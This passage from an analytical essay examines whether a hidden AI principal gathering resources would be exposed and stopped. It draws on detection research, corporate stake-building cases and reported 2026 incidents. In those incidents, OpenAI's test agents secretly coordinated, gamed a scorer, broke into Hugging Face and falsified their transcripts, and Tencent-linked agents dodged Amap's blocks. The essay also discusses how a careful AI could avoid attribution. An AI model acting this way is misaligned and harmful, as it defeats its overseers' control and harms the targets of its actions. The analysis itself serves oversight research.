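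In a 2015 thesis, Jonas Nick measured how much the basic rule misses. He used a flaw in some wallet software to learn which addresses belonged together in 37,585 wallets. Given one address, the rule found on average about 69% of the others in the same wallet. The rule can also link unrelated people, because several users can deliberately combine their payments into one transaction.

Even so, this is much better evidence than a coincidence in time. It doesn't depend on an estimate of what is normal, and outside news can't produce it, because news doesn't give strangers each other's signatures. Premise 4 is therefore strong wherever the principal has to pool money on a record that others can read. Company bank accounts leave similar traces, but normally only the banks and the authorities can see them.

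### Finding coordinated accounts on social media

Mobilization leaves subtler traces, and researchers have looked for them on social media, where one person or group can run many accounts that pretend to be strangers. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) assumes that real users are somewhat independent of each other and treats a surprising lack of independence as evidence of coordination.

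The method has four steps. Researchers choose a type of behaviour that coordinated accounts might share, such as posting the same pictures. They record which accounts did what. They then link pairs of accounts whose behaviour is unusually similar, giving less weight to common behaviour, since it isn't suspicious if thousands of accounts mention the same celebrity. Finally, they discard the weaker links and look for groups of accounts that are still connected.

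They tried this on Twitter in five ways. In one test, they looked for accounts that had used the same handle (the public name of an account) at different times, and found 7,879. One handle, which had become notorious in 2015 for an offensive tweet about President Obama, passed through 23 accounts in five days in 2017. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for 23 accounts to take turns using one handle, although a single account changing its handle would be unremarkable.

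Sharing the same pictures is more ambiguous evidence of a single principal. Among 2,945 accounts posting pictures about the Hong Kong protests, Pacheco and colleagues found three groups, totalling 315 accounts, whose members shared many of the same images. One group supported the protests and two opposed them. Committed supporters of a cause may well share the same pictures without anyone directing them.

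The largest group in a test on the 2018 US elections contained 404 accounts that had posted identical sequences of hashtags on one day. The sequences matched because the accounts' users had an app called Backfire Trump, which posted a message to the president from their accounts whenever someone died from gun violence. The method had correctly found that the accounts were acting together, but this didn't show that they had a single owner.

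Pacheco and colleagues say their method can't determine how accounts coordinate or whether the coordination is malicious or authentic. They also found that looking for automated accounts is a poor substitute for their method. In two of the three tests where they could check, bot-detection software rated most of the coordinated accounts as human-like.

It is harder to say how often the method errs. Pacheco and colleagues checked by hand whether accounts in the suspicious groups were really coordinated, and set their thresholds to keep false alarms low. These steps reveal little about the coordinated accounts they missed. They also did not formally test how often such similarities would arise by chance, leaving that to future work. The study is good evidence that someone with enough data can detect careless coordination, but much weaker evidence about whether they could detect a careful principal.

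### Do AI-run accounts weaken the evidence?

Many of these signals come from people saving effort. They copy one message to 100 accounts because writing 100 different messages and giving each account its own personality takes a lot of work. With AI, they can vary the messages and personalities with little effort.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of an emerging threat from groups of AI agents that work together and adaptively mimic human social behaviour. They cite research in which people rated cheap AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than human-written ones. If they are right, investigators will lose some of their easiest evidence. But they don't measure how often such groups escape detection, and they say the eventual impact isn't predetermined.

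Pacheco and colleagues expected that someone might use a language model to reword messages, so they looked at hashtags, which would probably stay the same across reworded messages aimed at the same audience. More generally, a principal can vary how its accounts write and when they post, but if it wants them to achieve something together, their actions have to converge somewhere, and an investigator can look for that convergence.

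Convergence on a goal has many innocent explanations. Rotating one name among 23 accounts is very suspicious, but 23 accounts that support the same candidate in different words may belong to 23 different voters. So AI probably doesn't remove all the evidence of coordination, but a common cause can explain more of what remains.

AI may also leave new traces. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about whether outsiders could detect an AI that had escaped human control. One suggested that AI agents may have recognisable habits, such as preferring certain domain names and cloud providers, or putting emojis in odd places. If the principal's 100 firms all used the same AI model, they might share these habits. But so would thousands of honest firms that used it, so the shared model is another common cause. Another interviewee expected this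 evidence to fade because agents increasingly write new software for each job.

### What can outsiders see?

Pooled detection needs someone who can see many firms at once. Bollinger and colleagues found large gaps in what investigators can see from open sources, meaning information available without special access. They call an AI agent that a company runs in its own cloud systems "almost entirely opaque" to outsiders. Any detailed records of what the agent did belong to the company and its suppliers, and some AI providers let business customers switch off logging of the model's inputs and outputs. An agent that runs entirely on its owner's hardware leaves external traces that are "close to zero".

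Some vendors supply AI agents to hundreds of companies as part of a commercial product. Each customer can see a filtered version of its own activity, but only the vendor can compare customers. If the principal's 100 firms all used the same product, its vendor might be the only party able to run a pooled test on them, and it might have no reason to try.

Bollinger and colleagues are more hopeful about monitoring the computers that run the most capable models, which belong to a small number of cloud providers. An agent that relies on one of these models has to send its requests there, and one interviewee called monitoring this traffic the most reliable detection strategy available. However, so many businesses now send similar requests that volume alone is weak evidence of such an agent. Investigators would have to look for unusual scale or timing, which again requires knowing what is usual.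 A security engineer told them that people in the field had spent years trying to flag abnormal computer behaviour automatically but "never really succeeded at that."

They also think attributing a strange pattern to a particular AI system is much harder than noticing it. One interviewee warned against reading too much into public payment records, including Bitcoin's.

Bollinger and colleagues base their conclusions on interviews and published research. When they wrote in June 2026, shortly before investigators had to trace real AI agents, they knew of no confirmed case on which to test their ideas. But the gaps they describe exist because of who keeps the records, so better statistics won't close them. An outsider may see 100 firms act on the same day but be unable to check whether the same AI directed them. A cloud provider that serves all 100 might be able to check, but it may not know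 which customers to compare unless somebody shares the outsider's list with it.

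## What happened when hidden holdings were brought together?

Companies have faced small versions of the consolidation problem when they quietly bought shares or land through banks or front companies and later had to combine or reveal their holdings. These companies were run by humans with ordinary commercial aims, so they are imperfect evidence about AI. But the records are good enough to establish what exposed the buyers, who resisted them and whether the resistance worked.

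### LVMH and Hermès

In October 2010 the luxury group LVMH surprised investors by announcing that it owned 14.2% of its rival Hermès. Three days later it said it had 17.1%. The fullest account of how LVMH built this stake is *Décision de la Commission des sanctions à l'égard de la société LVMH* (2013), a ruling by France's financial markets regulator, the AMF.

In 2001 and 2002, LVMH bought 4.9% of Hermès through subsidiaries in Luxembourg and Delaware, just below the 5% at which French law requires shareholders to disclose a stake. In 2008 it signed equity swaps with three banks. Each bank would pay LVMH for any rise in the price of a certain number of Hermès shares, and LVMH would pay the bank for any fall. Banks usually protect themselves against such a rise by buying the shares. So the banks owned the shares while LVMH had the gains and losses, and the contracts entitled LVMH only to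 cash, not shares.

LVMH held about 4.9% of Hermès, and the three banks held about 4.7%, 4.5% and 3%. Together the holdings came to about 17%, but nobody had to announce anything because each was below 5%. In December 2008 LVMH sold 84,284 Hermès shares. Without that sale, its direct stake would have passed 5% when Hermès cancelled some shares later that month.

In the 100-firm example, *s* was the most that one firm could hold without attracting attention. In LVMH's case, the law set *s* at just under 5%, and the amount LVMH could hide grew in proportion to the number of holders. The square root law didn't limit that amount, because nobody was combining evidence about different holders.

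LVMH's stake stayed secret until the company decided to take the shares behind its swaps. In June 2010 it asked its three banks whether it could take shares instead of cash, and two agreed. The third, CA-CIB, refused after its lawyers warned that it might later seem to have helped a client get around the disclosure rules. In October CA-CIB agreed, on condition that LVMH first tell the market about its stake. LVMH's board also heard that accounting rules would require the company to name the swaps in its 2010 accounts if it kept them until they expired in 2011. The board voted to take the shares on 21 October. The first two banks delivered theirs on 22 October, and LVMH announced its stake on 23 October.

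Pooling therefore exposed LVMH, as premise 4 says it should, but no investigator caught it. LVMH crossed a legal threshold and announced itself.

The Hermès family replied within a day that it held nearly three quarters of the company and was united. Six weeks later it announced a plan to put more than 50% of Hermès into a single family holding company, in effect answering LVMH's consolidation with its own. While relatives held their shares separately, a buyer could approach them one at a time, as had already happened. The banks had acquired about 7% of Hermès from sellers LVMH pointed out to them, and the AMF traced those shares to a family shareholder. Once the majority was in one company, no relative could sell a piece of it alone. In Gelman's nine-person committee, a coalition likewise gives everyone outside it a reason to form another.

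The case is a weaker test of premise 5 than it looks, because LVMH could not have taken control however fast it moved. The family had its majority before LVMH appeared, and Hermès's legal structure gave control to a partner company that only the founder's descendants owned. LVMH said it didn't want control, although the bank Rothschild had worked on takeover scenarios four times since 2006.

LVMH's punishment came late and was small compared with its gains. The AMF opened an investigation within two weeks of the announcement but did not fine LVMH until June 2013. The fine was €8 million, while LVMH's board had heard in 2010 that the swaps had gained more than €1 billion on paper. LVMH called the penalty "unfounded" and said it would appeal, according to Reuters' *LVMH fined 8 million euros over Hermes stake-building*. It later decided not to, and by then it owned 23.1% of Hermès, as FashionNetwork's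 *LVMH will not appeal AMF fine over Hermes* reports. LVMH kept the stake until 2014, when it distributed the shares to its own shareholders under a settlement.

### Porsche and Volkswagen

Porsche was known to be buying Volkswagen shares in 2008, but it hid the size of its total position. In September it held 35.14% of the voting shares, which Porsche SE's *Porsche concludes mandatory offer* (2008) describes as de facto control. On Sunday 26 October, it revealed in Porsche SE's *Porsche heads for domination agreement* (2008) that it held 42.6%, plus options on another 31.5%. These options paid out in cash, like LVMH's swaps, and German rules did not require Porsche to disclose them, as *Porsche makes a further €6.84bn on VW options* explains.

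The total was 74.1%, and Porsche was aiming for 75%, which would open the way to a domination agreement, a contract under German law that lets one company direct another. The last percentage point was therefore worth far more than the one before it, as with other assets whose value depends on reaching a threshold.

Porsche revealed its position even though no disclosure deadline required it to. It said it had found far more short sellers than expected, investors who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The disclosure was supposed to let them buy back their shares without rushing, but they panicked. The German state of Lower Saxony owned about 20% of Volkswagen, so if the banks behind the options had bought shares to protect themselves, only about 6% was left for everyone else. The share price jumped and short sellers made large losses.

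The jump also made Volkswagen's remaining shares more expensive for Porsche. Porsche's finance director said soon afterwards that the company wasn't ready to buy at "ridiculous prices", the broadcaster DW reported. By the following summer Porsche had written down the value of its options and was arranging to sell most of them to Qatar, according to the Sovereign Wealth Fund Institute's *Porsche Automobil Holding SE*. Porsche never got its domination agreement. Volkswagen later bought Porsche's carmaking business, although Porsche's holding company kept a majority of Volkswagen's votes.

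Lower Saxony opposed Porsche's takeover of Volkswagen, but Porsche's debts and the financial crisis probably did more to stop it. Once exposed, an owner can fail even without united resistance, because the holdings it still needs have become too expensive.

### When does the law count separate holders as one?

Both LVMH and Porsche used contracts that gave them an interest in shares without legal ownership. Disclosure rules are meant to reveal such contracts, as well as agreements between shareholders who seem separate.

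In the United States, section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 applies to anyone who becomes the beneficial owner of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares. A beneficial owner is anyone with the power to vote or sell the shares, regardless of whose name is on them. The law treats people who agree to act together in buying, holding, voting or selling shares as one person, called a group.

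Suppose each of the 100 firms owns 0.1% of a listed company. If the firms are independent, none of them has to report anything. If they agree to vote together, they become a group with 10% and must report it, even if nobody buys another share. If one principal has controlled them all from the start, it is the beneficial owner of the whole 10% and should have reported its stake when the total passed 5%. A hidden principal's duty to report therefore arises before the firms have done anything together, which is earlier than premise 4 requires.

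The reporting deadline matters too, because a buyer can keep buying at the old price until then. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, shortened the initial deadline from ten days to five business days. It had also proposed treating some holders of cash-settled derivatives as owners of the underlying shares, but instead of adopting that rule, it issued guidance on when such holders might count as owners.

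Other countries have similar rules on "acting in concert". Under the UK's Takeover Code, people act in concert if they have an agreement or understanding, even an informal one, to cooperate to gain control of a company. If their combined holding reaches 30% of the votes, they normally have to offer to buy out the other shareholders.

France also obliges large shareholders to make such an offer, so Hermès relatives who pooled more than half the company would ordinarily have had to bid for the rest. To avoid this, they needed an exemption from the AMF, which granted it in January 2011, about a month after they announced their plan. LVMH, by contrast, had been able to prepare in secret for years without such permission.

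Rules on groups add up holdings that look harmless one at a time, which makes them a legal form of pooled detection. But they depend on holders reporting themselves, though regulators do catch some who don't. The AMF (2022) fined one person and five companies over reporting failures connected with acting in concert during a takeover bid, and the AMF (2025) fined shareholders of the company SMCP a total of €1.7 million for reporting failures and false or misleading information. These penalties came after the event. A principal willing to break the law loses little by staying silent unless somebody already suspects it.

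### Disney in Florida

No rule like the 5% rule required Disney to reveal how much land it was buying in central Florida in the 1960s. The company wanted one enormous site for a resort, so the parcels were complementary assets. Owners who knew Disney was the buyer might have held out for far higher prices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Disney used shell companies to start its Magic Kingdom* (2016). Disney therefore bought through companies with names like Tomahawk Properties and M.T. Lott.

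Disney used nine of these front companies, according to the state archive Florida Memory. By mid-1965 they had bought more than 27,000 acres for just over $5 million, or less than $200 an acre. Shortly after Disney announced its plans, an acre nearby sold for $131,000, according to The Walt Disney Company.

Newspapers reported the secret purchase of land for Walt Disney World five months before they named Disney as the buyer. On 27 May 1965 the Miami Herald reported that a law firm with $5 million in cash had assembled a huge site near Orlando. The Miami Herald's *The secret Florida land deal that became Walt Disney World* describes the buyer as a mystery at the time, with one guess being an atomic energy laboratory. The Orlando Sentinel (1965) named Disney on 24 October, after putting together scraps of information. One estate agent had handled six or seven parcels involving money from California.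 Another was handing out maps that labelled the land "Disney's Property". Disney let Florida's governor confirm the story the next day.

Disney had hidden its identity from landowners who might raise their prices. By then most of them had sold, and Disney had most of its land. It had planned to make an announcement on 15 November, so the newspaper exposed it about three weeks early. Disney still needed the state's help to develop the site as it wished. Florida wanted the resort, and in 1967 its legislature created a special district that gave the company many of the powers of a local government.

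### Flannery Associates in Solano County

Flannery Associates used the same approach in Solano County, a farming area northeast of San Francisco, and has had much less success. It had been buying farmland secretly since 2018, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California Forever tech billionaires hire Democratic dealmakers* (2026). SFist's *California Forever Team Adds Two Former Newsom Aides In Clear Political Ploy* (2026) reports that it spent about $900 million on roughly 50,000 acres near Travis Air Force Base. That is about $18,000 an acre. The purchases caused unease because of the base, and in August 2023 the New York Times identified the people behind them as a group of wealthy technology investors. They wanted to build a new city under the name California Forever, and it may eventually house 400,000 people.

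California Forever kept its land, but it couldn't build a city there without public consent, which it hadn't needed to buy farms from willing sellers. In 2024 it proposed a ballot measure to rezone 17,500 acres, then withdrew it after stiff opposition, according to CBS News' *Suisun City, California Forever announce deal*. A highly critical report by county officials had also hurt the measure.

California Forever then looked for ways around a countywide vote. The most promising option is for Suisun City, which has fewer than 30,000 residents, to annex part of the land and approve the development itself. The city would become ten times larger. Some residents object, and local groups have started petitions to remove council members.

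The investors also hired two former leaders of the state legislature and asked for a law to speed up a shipyard on their land. That effort stalled in the summer of 2026. The shipbuilder Saronic took its $3 billion yard to Texas, and in August the county's supervisors voted three to two to oppose the draft law for that session, as CBS News' *Solano supervisors oppose last-minute draft legislation to shore up Collinsville shipbuilding* (2026) reports. CBS News' *Newsom responds after Solano County supervisors stall talks on Collinsville shipbuilding* reports that one of the area's legislators said there were no plans to introduce the draft law before the session ended.

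In late October, Suisun City was still exploring annexation, according to KQED's *California Forever Isn't on the Ballot* (2026). Early returns from the November election suggested that the city's mayor would keep her seat (Jones, 2026, *Early results show Hernandez likely to keep Suisun mayoral seat*). More than three years after it was exposed, California Forever owns the land but still can't build its city there.

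Secrecy probably saved the investors money, as it did Disney, but it also created a political problem. The Los Angeles Times reports that it bred distrust among residents, whose cooperation the investors now need. Disney, by luck or judgement, wanted something that the authorities also wanted.

### How do the cases compare?

| | Holding at exposure | What exposed it | Response | Did the principal get what it wanted? |
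|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVMH | 14.2% of Hermès, then 17.1% | Swapping contracts for shares, which triggered a legal duty to disclose | Family statement in one day, pooling plan in six weeks, fine after 32 months | Large profit, no control |
| Porsche | 42.6% of Volkswagen, plus options on 31.5% | Its own announcement | Short sellers drove up the price within days | Majority of votes, but no domination agreement |
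| Disney | Over 27,000 acres | Local rumours and newspapers | Governor's confirmation in one day, little resistance | Yes |
| Flannery | About 50,000 acres | Concern about an air base, then journalists | Opposition led it to withdraw a ballot measure the next year | Has the land, but not permission for the city |

Only LVMH fits premise 4 neatly, because using its scattered interests together exposed them. For Disney and Flannery, premise 1 failed first, because their buying became too large to hide and attracted attention while it was still under way. Land is particularly hard to accumulate unnoticed, because neighbours talk and every sale leaves a public record.

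Exposure alone did not make any of the four lose what they already owned. It made their next steps harder or more expensive, and sometimes blocked them. If the holdings are dangerous in themselves, premise 5 holds only if others also take them away or disable them.

### What about holdings that nobody discovered?

The table above lists only principals who were exposed, so it can't be used to estimate how often exposure happens. It would look the same if these four companies were the only ones that had ever gathered large holdings in secret, an exposure rate of 100%, or if another 396 had done so and were never discovered, a rate of 1%.

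LVMH was nearly one of the missing cases. Its direct stake in Hermès stayed hidden for about eight years, and its swaps for more than two. If Hermès's share price had collapsed in 2009, LVMH might have ended the swaps at a loss and never owned the shares. It had not disclosed in its published accounts that the swaps were concentrated on Hermès, so outsiders might never have learned how close it had come to a 17% stake.

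The missing cases bias the record in two ways. Exposure looks more certain than it is because owners who were never discovered are left out. But early failures can be missing too. If a buyer's plan collapses after the third parcel because an estate agent talks, it is unlikely to make the national news. Leaving out these failures makes it look easier than it is to gather large holdings quietly.

The list is also biased toward principals that expected to come into the open eventually. LVMH wanted to be a recognised shareholder, Porsche wanted a formal right to direct Volkswagen, and the land buyers wanted to build things that millions of people could see. They used secrecy mainly to keep their costs down until then. Their exposure is therefore weak evidence about a principal content to stay hidden for good.

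A better test would start with a sample of hidden owners chosen without knowing whether they had ever used their holdings together. Leaks come closer to such a sample than news stories do. The Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of a law firm's records, exposed clients whether or not their shell companies had done anything conspicuous. But most people who hide assets aren't trying to control anything, so even a leak would contain few good comparisons.

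### How much carries over to an AI principal?

An AI would share LVMH's dependence on intermediaries. Intermediaries held most of LVMH's interest in Hermès, and they had lawyers, reputations and their own reasons to refuse to cooperate. An AI that held computers through cloud providers, or money through banks, would also need their cooperation to move these assets, and one cautious compliance officer could delay the move or ask who the real client was. The AI could reduce this risk by using intermediaries it controlled, but it would have to acquire them first.

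The need for consent applies less well to an AI. The AI headquarters in Karnofsky's scenario would need land, building permits and a lot of electricity, as a new city does. But the authorities could approve it without knowing who the principal is. A front company could apply openly to build an ordinary data centre, and a town that wanted the jobs might welcome it as Florida welcomed Disney. An AI that was ready to use force also would not withdraw just because it expected to lose a vote.

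The greatest difference between these cases and a misaligned AI's is what would happen after exposure. LVMH and the landowners in California kept their property because the law protected it, and their opponents wanted only to limit them. Courts would have little reason to protect a misaligned AI's holdings once its plan was known. Governments could freeze its accounts and cut off its electricity far sooner than the AMF could fine LVMH, if they believed the evidence and knew which accounts to freeze.

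However, the Hermès family was unusually well placed to resist. It already had a majority, its members shared an obvious interest, and they learned from a single announcement exactly who the buyer was and how much it held. The family still took six weeks to announce a plan for pooling its shares and another month to get permission. Governments facing a hidden AI would start with less information and more reasons to disagree.

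## How long does it take to identify the principal, and does anyone then respond?

Unlike LVMH, a misaligned AI would not announce itself, so others would have to identify it and then act in time. Premise 5 treats four events as one. People have to notice an act, see that many apparently separate actors share a source (exposure), identify that source (attribution), and stop it.

Any of these four steps can fail or come late, and different people may be responsible for each. If each step had an 80% chance of happening in time, given that the earlier ones had, the chance of all four happening in time would be only 41%. The argument's conclusion, that a bid for decisive power will fail, is justified only if that chance is close to 100%.

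Two incidents in 2026 show how long the gaps can be. Both involved AI agents, which are AI models that use tools such as web browsers to carry out tasks. Neither was a takeover attempt, but investigators in both cases had to trace many agents to their source.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running the agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages in a software store they all used, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of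 them joined the attack.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they were supposed to exploit turned out to be useless, so they looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer instead. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

Accounts of the incident disagree about when it began. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, traces its origins to May 7 and says the agents entered Hugging Face's servers on July 9. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says a training run started on May 7, based on a video of a talk by OpenAI staff.

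OpenAI's August technical report settles most of the dates. An agent left the first note, asking whether anyone had a missing file, on May 12. Agents opened a new message board on July 8, after OpenAI had shut down the old one, and got into Hugging Face's own systems on July 11. They had begun storing material in somebody's account at a different company on July 9, which may explain the earlier date. METR's investigators, who did not see OpenAI's report before publication, also date the attack from July 11. The best dates are therefore May 12 for the first message and July 11 to 13 for the intrusion.

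### OpenAI noticed early and stopped late

OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' behaviour weeks before the attack. Around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also noticed forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm. Responders correctly traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

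On July 4 the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the software store. OpenAI took it offline the next day, discovered that someone had gained administrator access to it, and closed the holes it knew about. But the leaders of incident response did not realise that the agents had built a message board, or how much their messages mattered. Testing resumed on July 7, and the agents had a new board the next day.

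This is an awkward case for premise 5, because OpenAI had evidence of what the agents were doing, owned the computers they were using, and could have stopped them at any time. The people with the evidence did not think it was serious enough, and others who might have disagreed did not have all of it.

### How the two companies made the connection

On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, without knowing whose they were. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

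On July 19, OpenAI's security tool raised another alarm about the software store. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its intruder. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's software store and the outside account where the agents kept their files. These matches showed that the companies were probably investigating the same incident.

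Attribution came nine days after the agents got into Hugging Face and four days after the public disclosure. The agents had taken less than 13 hours to go from running their own commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level control across several groups of the company's computers.

By July 20 the intrusion had been over for a week. METR reports that it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, for reasons its investigators could not determine. Hugging Face had meanwhile contained the attack without knowing where it came from.

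Stopping an attack therefore doesn't always require attribution, which supports premise 5. But Hugging Face could protect only itself, and only somebody who knew the attack's source could shut that source down. On July 19, agents running on another OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of OpenAI's software store.

Full identification took longer still. METR's investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August and published their findings on August 26. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, but the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely heavily on other AI agents to read them, and these were often unreliable. Some transcripts were also wrong, because the agents under investigation had found a way to make the record show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts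 METR examined contained such substitutions. All the substitutions METR saw were small, but a hidden principal that controlled its own logs could presumably falsify more.

Another incident went unexplained for longer. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports that agents made more than 15,000 edits to a programming wiki in May and June. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, a moderator started deleting pages in June, and the agents responded by making backups. Outside researchers discovered what had happened only in late August. They used user names and server logs to link the edits to OpenAI, which said it could not respond to findings it had not been allowed to read. The moderator had noticed the pages within weeks, but public attribution took until September.

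### The agents on Tencent Cloud

On September 28, a group of agents began trying to extract data from Amap, a Chinese map service owned by Alibaba, about which entrances visitors use at parks, museums and zoos. When Amap blocked them, they tried to get around its defences, mostly without success. TechRadar's *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior* reports more than 2,600 attempts in 11 days.

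Researchers called the Swarmchasers came across the agents after nearly a week. The agents were using a public security service that keeps open records of the pages it visits, and they sent their results to online inboxes that revealed where their creators were connecting from. In a preliminary report on October 4, the researchers traced 15 of the 16 inboxes they could read to Tencent Cloud, a computer rental service run by Alibaba's rival Tencent. The last inbox seemed to belong to a person in Iraq who had nothing to do with the agents.

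Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* reports that one message arrived one second after the inbox was created and 35 seconds before the inbox's address appeared anywhere in public. Only the system that had created the inbox could have had the address by then.

This didn't prove that Tencent was responsible, because anyone can rent its computers. The messages had also passed through a machine whose name suggested Hunyuan, Tencent's family of AI models, but whoever runs a machine can name it anything. The agents had labelled 211 of their requests "claude", after the models made by the American company Anthropic, but the researchers thought this label was almost certainly misleading. In a small test, one of Tencent's models had called itself Claude in 29 of 36 answers.

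The Swarmchasers talked to the agents by hiding an invitation in the text of a website. One agent described its task but declined to give details about its system. The researchers still could not establish in their full report which model was running, as TechRadar's *Thanks again for your help!* explains.

That report appeared on October 14, and Tencent acknowledged the activity two days later, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *腾讯称AI代理有未预见浏览行为*. Tencent said the agents came from an evaluation of other companies' models, not from Hunyuan. If so, the early evidence correctly pointed to Tencent but misidentified the model. But Tencent had an obvious interest in saying this, and it did not name the models.

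| | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Tencent Cloud agents and Amap |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the activity | July 11 | September 28 |
| First public report | July 16 | October 4 |
| Attribution to a company | July 20 | Suspected October 4, acknowledged October 16 |
| End of the activity | July 13 | October 8 |
| Which models were running? | Two OpenAI models | Not established |

### What gave the source away?

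In both cases investigators relied on something unrelated parties would be very unlikely to share. The Hugging Face intruder and OpenAI's agents had the same stolen credentials and the same storage account. The Amap agents used inboxes created from the same cloud. This method is closer to using signatures to link Bitcoin addresses than to pooled detection.

Simultaneous action was much less informative. As many as 14 of the Amap runs were active at once, but each dealt with a different place, and the Swarmchasers found no sign that they were communicating. The runs' shared instructions were enough to explain the simultaneous activity. Exame's *Agentes de IA tentam driblar proteções do 'Google Maps' chinês* (2026) notes that running at the same time doesn't show that agents exchange information.

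A group with a shared source can also have a shared plan that didn't come from that source. OpenAI's agents had a plan, but nobody at OpenAI had given it to them. An investigator who finds that 100 firms have one owner still has to find out whether they're working together and, if they are, whether their owner told them to.

Neither case is a hard test of attribution. The Amap agents apparently made little effort to hide where they were running, and OpenAI's agents were trying to deceive a scorer more than an investigator. A careful principal would give each of its 100 firms separate accounts and suppliers. The firms would still need a channel for receiving orders, which might give them away if investigators found it.

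### Would investigators know that the principal was an AI?

Identifying the company an attack came from doesn't establish whether a human or an AI directed it. Hugging Face knew that AI agents had carried out the July attack, but even if it had traced them to OpenAI on the first day, it would not have known whether an employee, or a criminal who had broken into OpenAI's computers, had given them orders. To rule this out, somebody had to read the agents' messages and reasoning, which only OpenAI had.

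A response could fail if it reaches only the registered owner and not the principal. If the police arrest the registered owner of 100 firms but the principal is an AI running on rented computers, the AI can hire someone else to be the registered owner.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects an AI's actions to a human principal, such as the person or company that sent it. "Thick" identification sorts AIs into separate, lasting agents, each with its own coherent goals. They argue that the law needs both, because the humans behind an AI often can't predict or monitor what it will do, and penalties can influence the AI itself only if they fall on the right one.

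Thick identification is the harder of the two. Arbel and colleagues imagine a person who asks an AI to speed up their home internet connection. The AI makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out a group of small, cheap models to investigate. Months later the FBI arrives because one of these AIs used a defence contractor's network. The original and its copies might count as one agent because they started out identical, or as 18 because each has since had its own task and memory. The small models, which no longer exist, might have been separate agents or merely tools of the others.

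The same question has no clear answer for the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. They ran on two models, which suggests two agents, but each had its own task to pass, which suggests 700. They also took on work for the group, and some risked their own scores on experiments that could teach the others something useful. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that started with this one.

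The agents seem best described as a coalition with a busy organiser. If so, the argument's picture of one hidden principal doesn't quite fit, because the agents did not begin as anyone's fronts. They came from similar training, faced similar impossible tasks and found each other. Removing the organiser might have slowed them down, but others could have taken its place. When OpenAI closed the first message board, agents in later tests built a second.

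### Would registering AI-run companies help?

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which AIs would run but identifiable humans would have to own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its official actions would carry a digital certificate, and an action without the certificate would not legally count as the A-corp's. The AI in charge could also use the certificate to give other AIs limited powers.

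Thin identification would follow from the ownership rule. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identification to emerge more gradually. AIs need money and computers whatever their goals, so an AI in charge of an A-corp would be careful to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would lose their resources to disloyal AIs and eventually fail. Those that survived would behave like single agents with coherent goals and respond to fines and lawsuits.

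This would give investigators a reliable record of which A-corp had signed each contract or rented each computer. It would help them less in finding a hidden principal, because an AI could run 100 A-corps through copies of itself and recruit a different human owner for each. Every A-corp would have a coherent goal, as Arbel and colleagues predict, but all 100 would have the same goal, and the register would list them as separate agents even though one AI ran them all.

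The scheme covers acts whose legal validity matters to the AI, such as buying property. A break-in doesn't need a certificate, so the scheme would reveal more about how a principal built up its holdings than about an attack. Arbel and colleagues recognise that AIs and the people behind them will often want to hide who is responsible, and that copying a model is vastly easier than setting up a company. They would require A-corps by law, and suggest enforcing the rules at chokepoints such as access to computing power.

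### Do others unite against a threat they can see?

Premise 5 assumes that once people have identified the principal, they will resist together. The nearest well-studied parallel is balance-of-power theory, which predicts that states will combine against any state that threatens to dominate them. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth et al., 2007) tests this prediction against eight case studies of state systems outside modern Europe, covering more than 2,000 years.

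They found no general tendency towards balance. States sometimes united in time, but often a rising power came to dominate the whole system. In ancient China, for example, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BCE. Its rivals knew that Qin was dangerous and had formed several alliances against it, but Qin broke these up with bribes and separate deals. Qi, the last of the six to fall, had stood aside while Qin conquered the other five.

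Wohlforth and colleagues offer several reasons for such failures. States may be unsure which of their neighbours is the greatest threat, and they often find it hard to copy the institutions that made the rising state strong. Each would also prefer to let others do the fighting.

A simple example shows how strong this last temptation can be. Suppose ten states each stand to lose 100 if a rising power wins, which it certainly will if nobody resists. Each state that joins the resistance gives up 20 and lowers the rising power's chance of winning by ten percentage points. Joining reduces a state's expected loss from the rising power's victory by only 10, so it is better off staying out whatever the others do. Yet if all ten joined, each would lose 20 instead of 100.

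These findings are evidence against assuming that exposure is enough, but they concern states that could often make a deal with the winner. If an AI threatened to kill everyone, its opponents would have much less reason to stand aside. However, the AI would have strong reason to hide that threat, and it could offer some opponents a deal, as Qin did.

### The conquistadors

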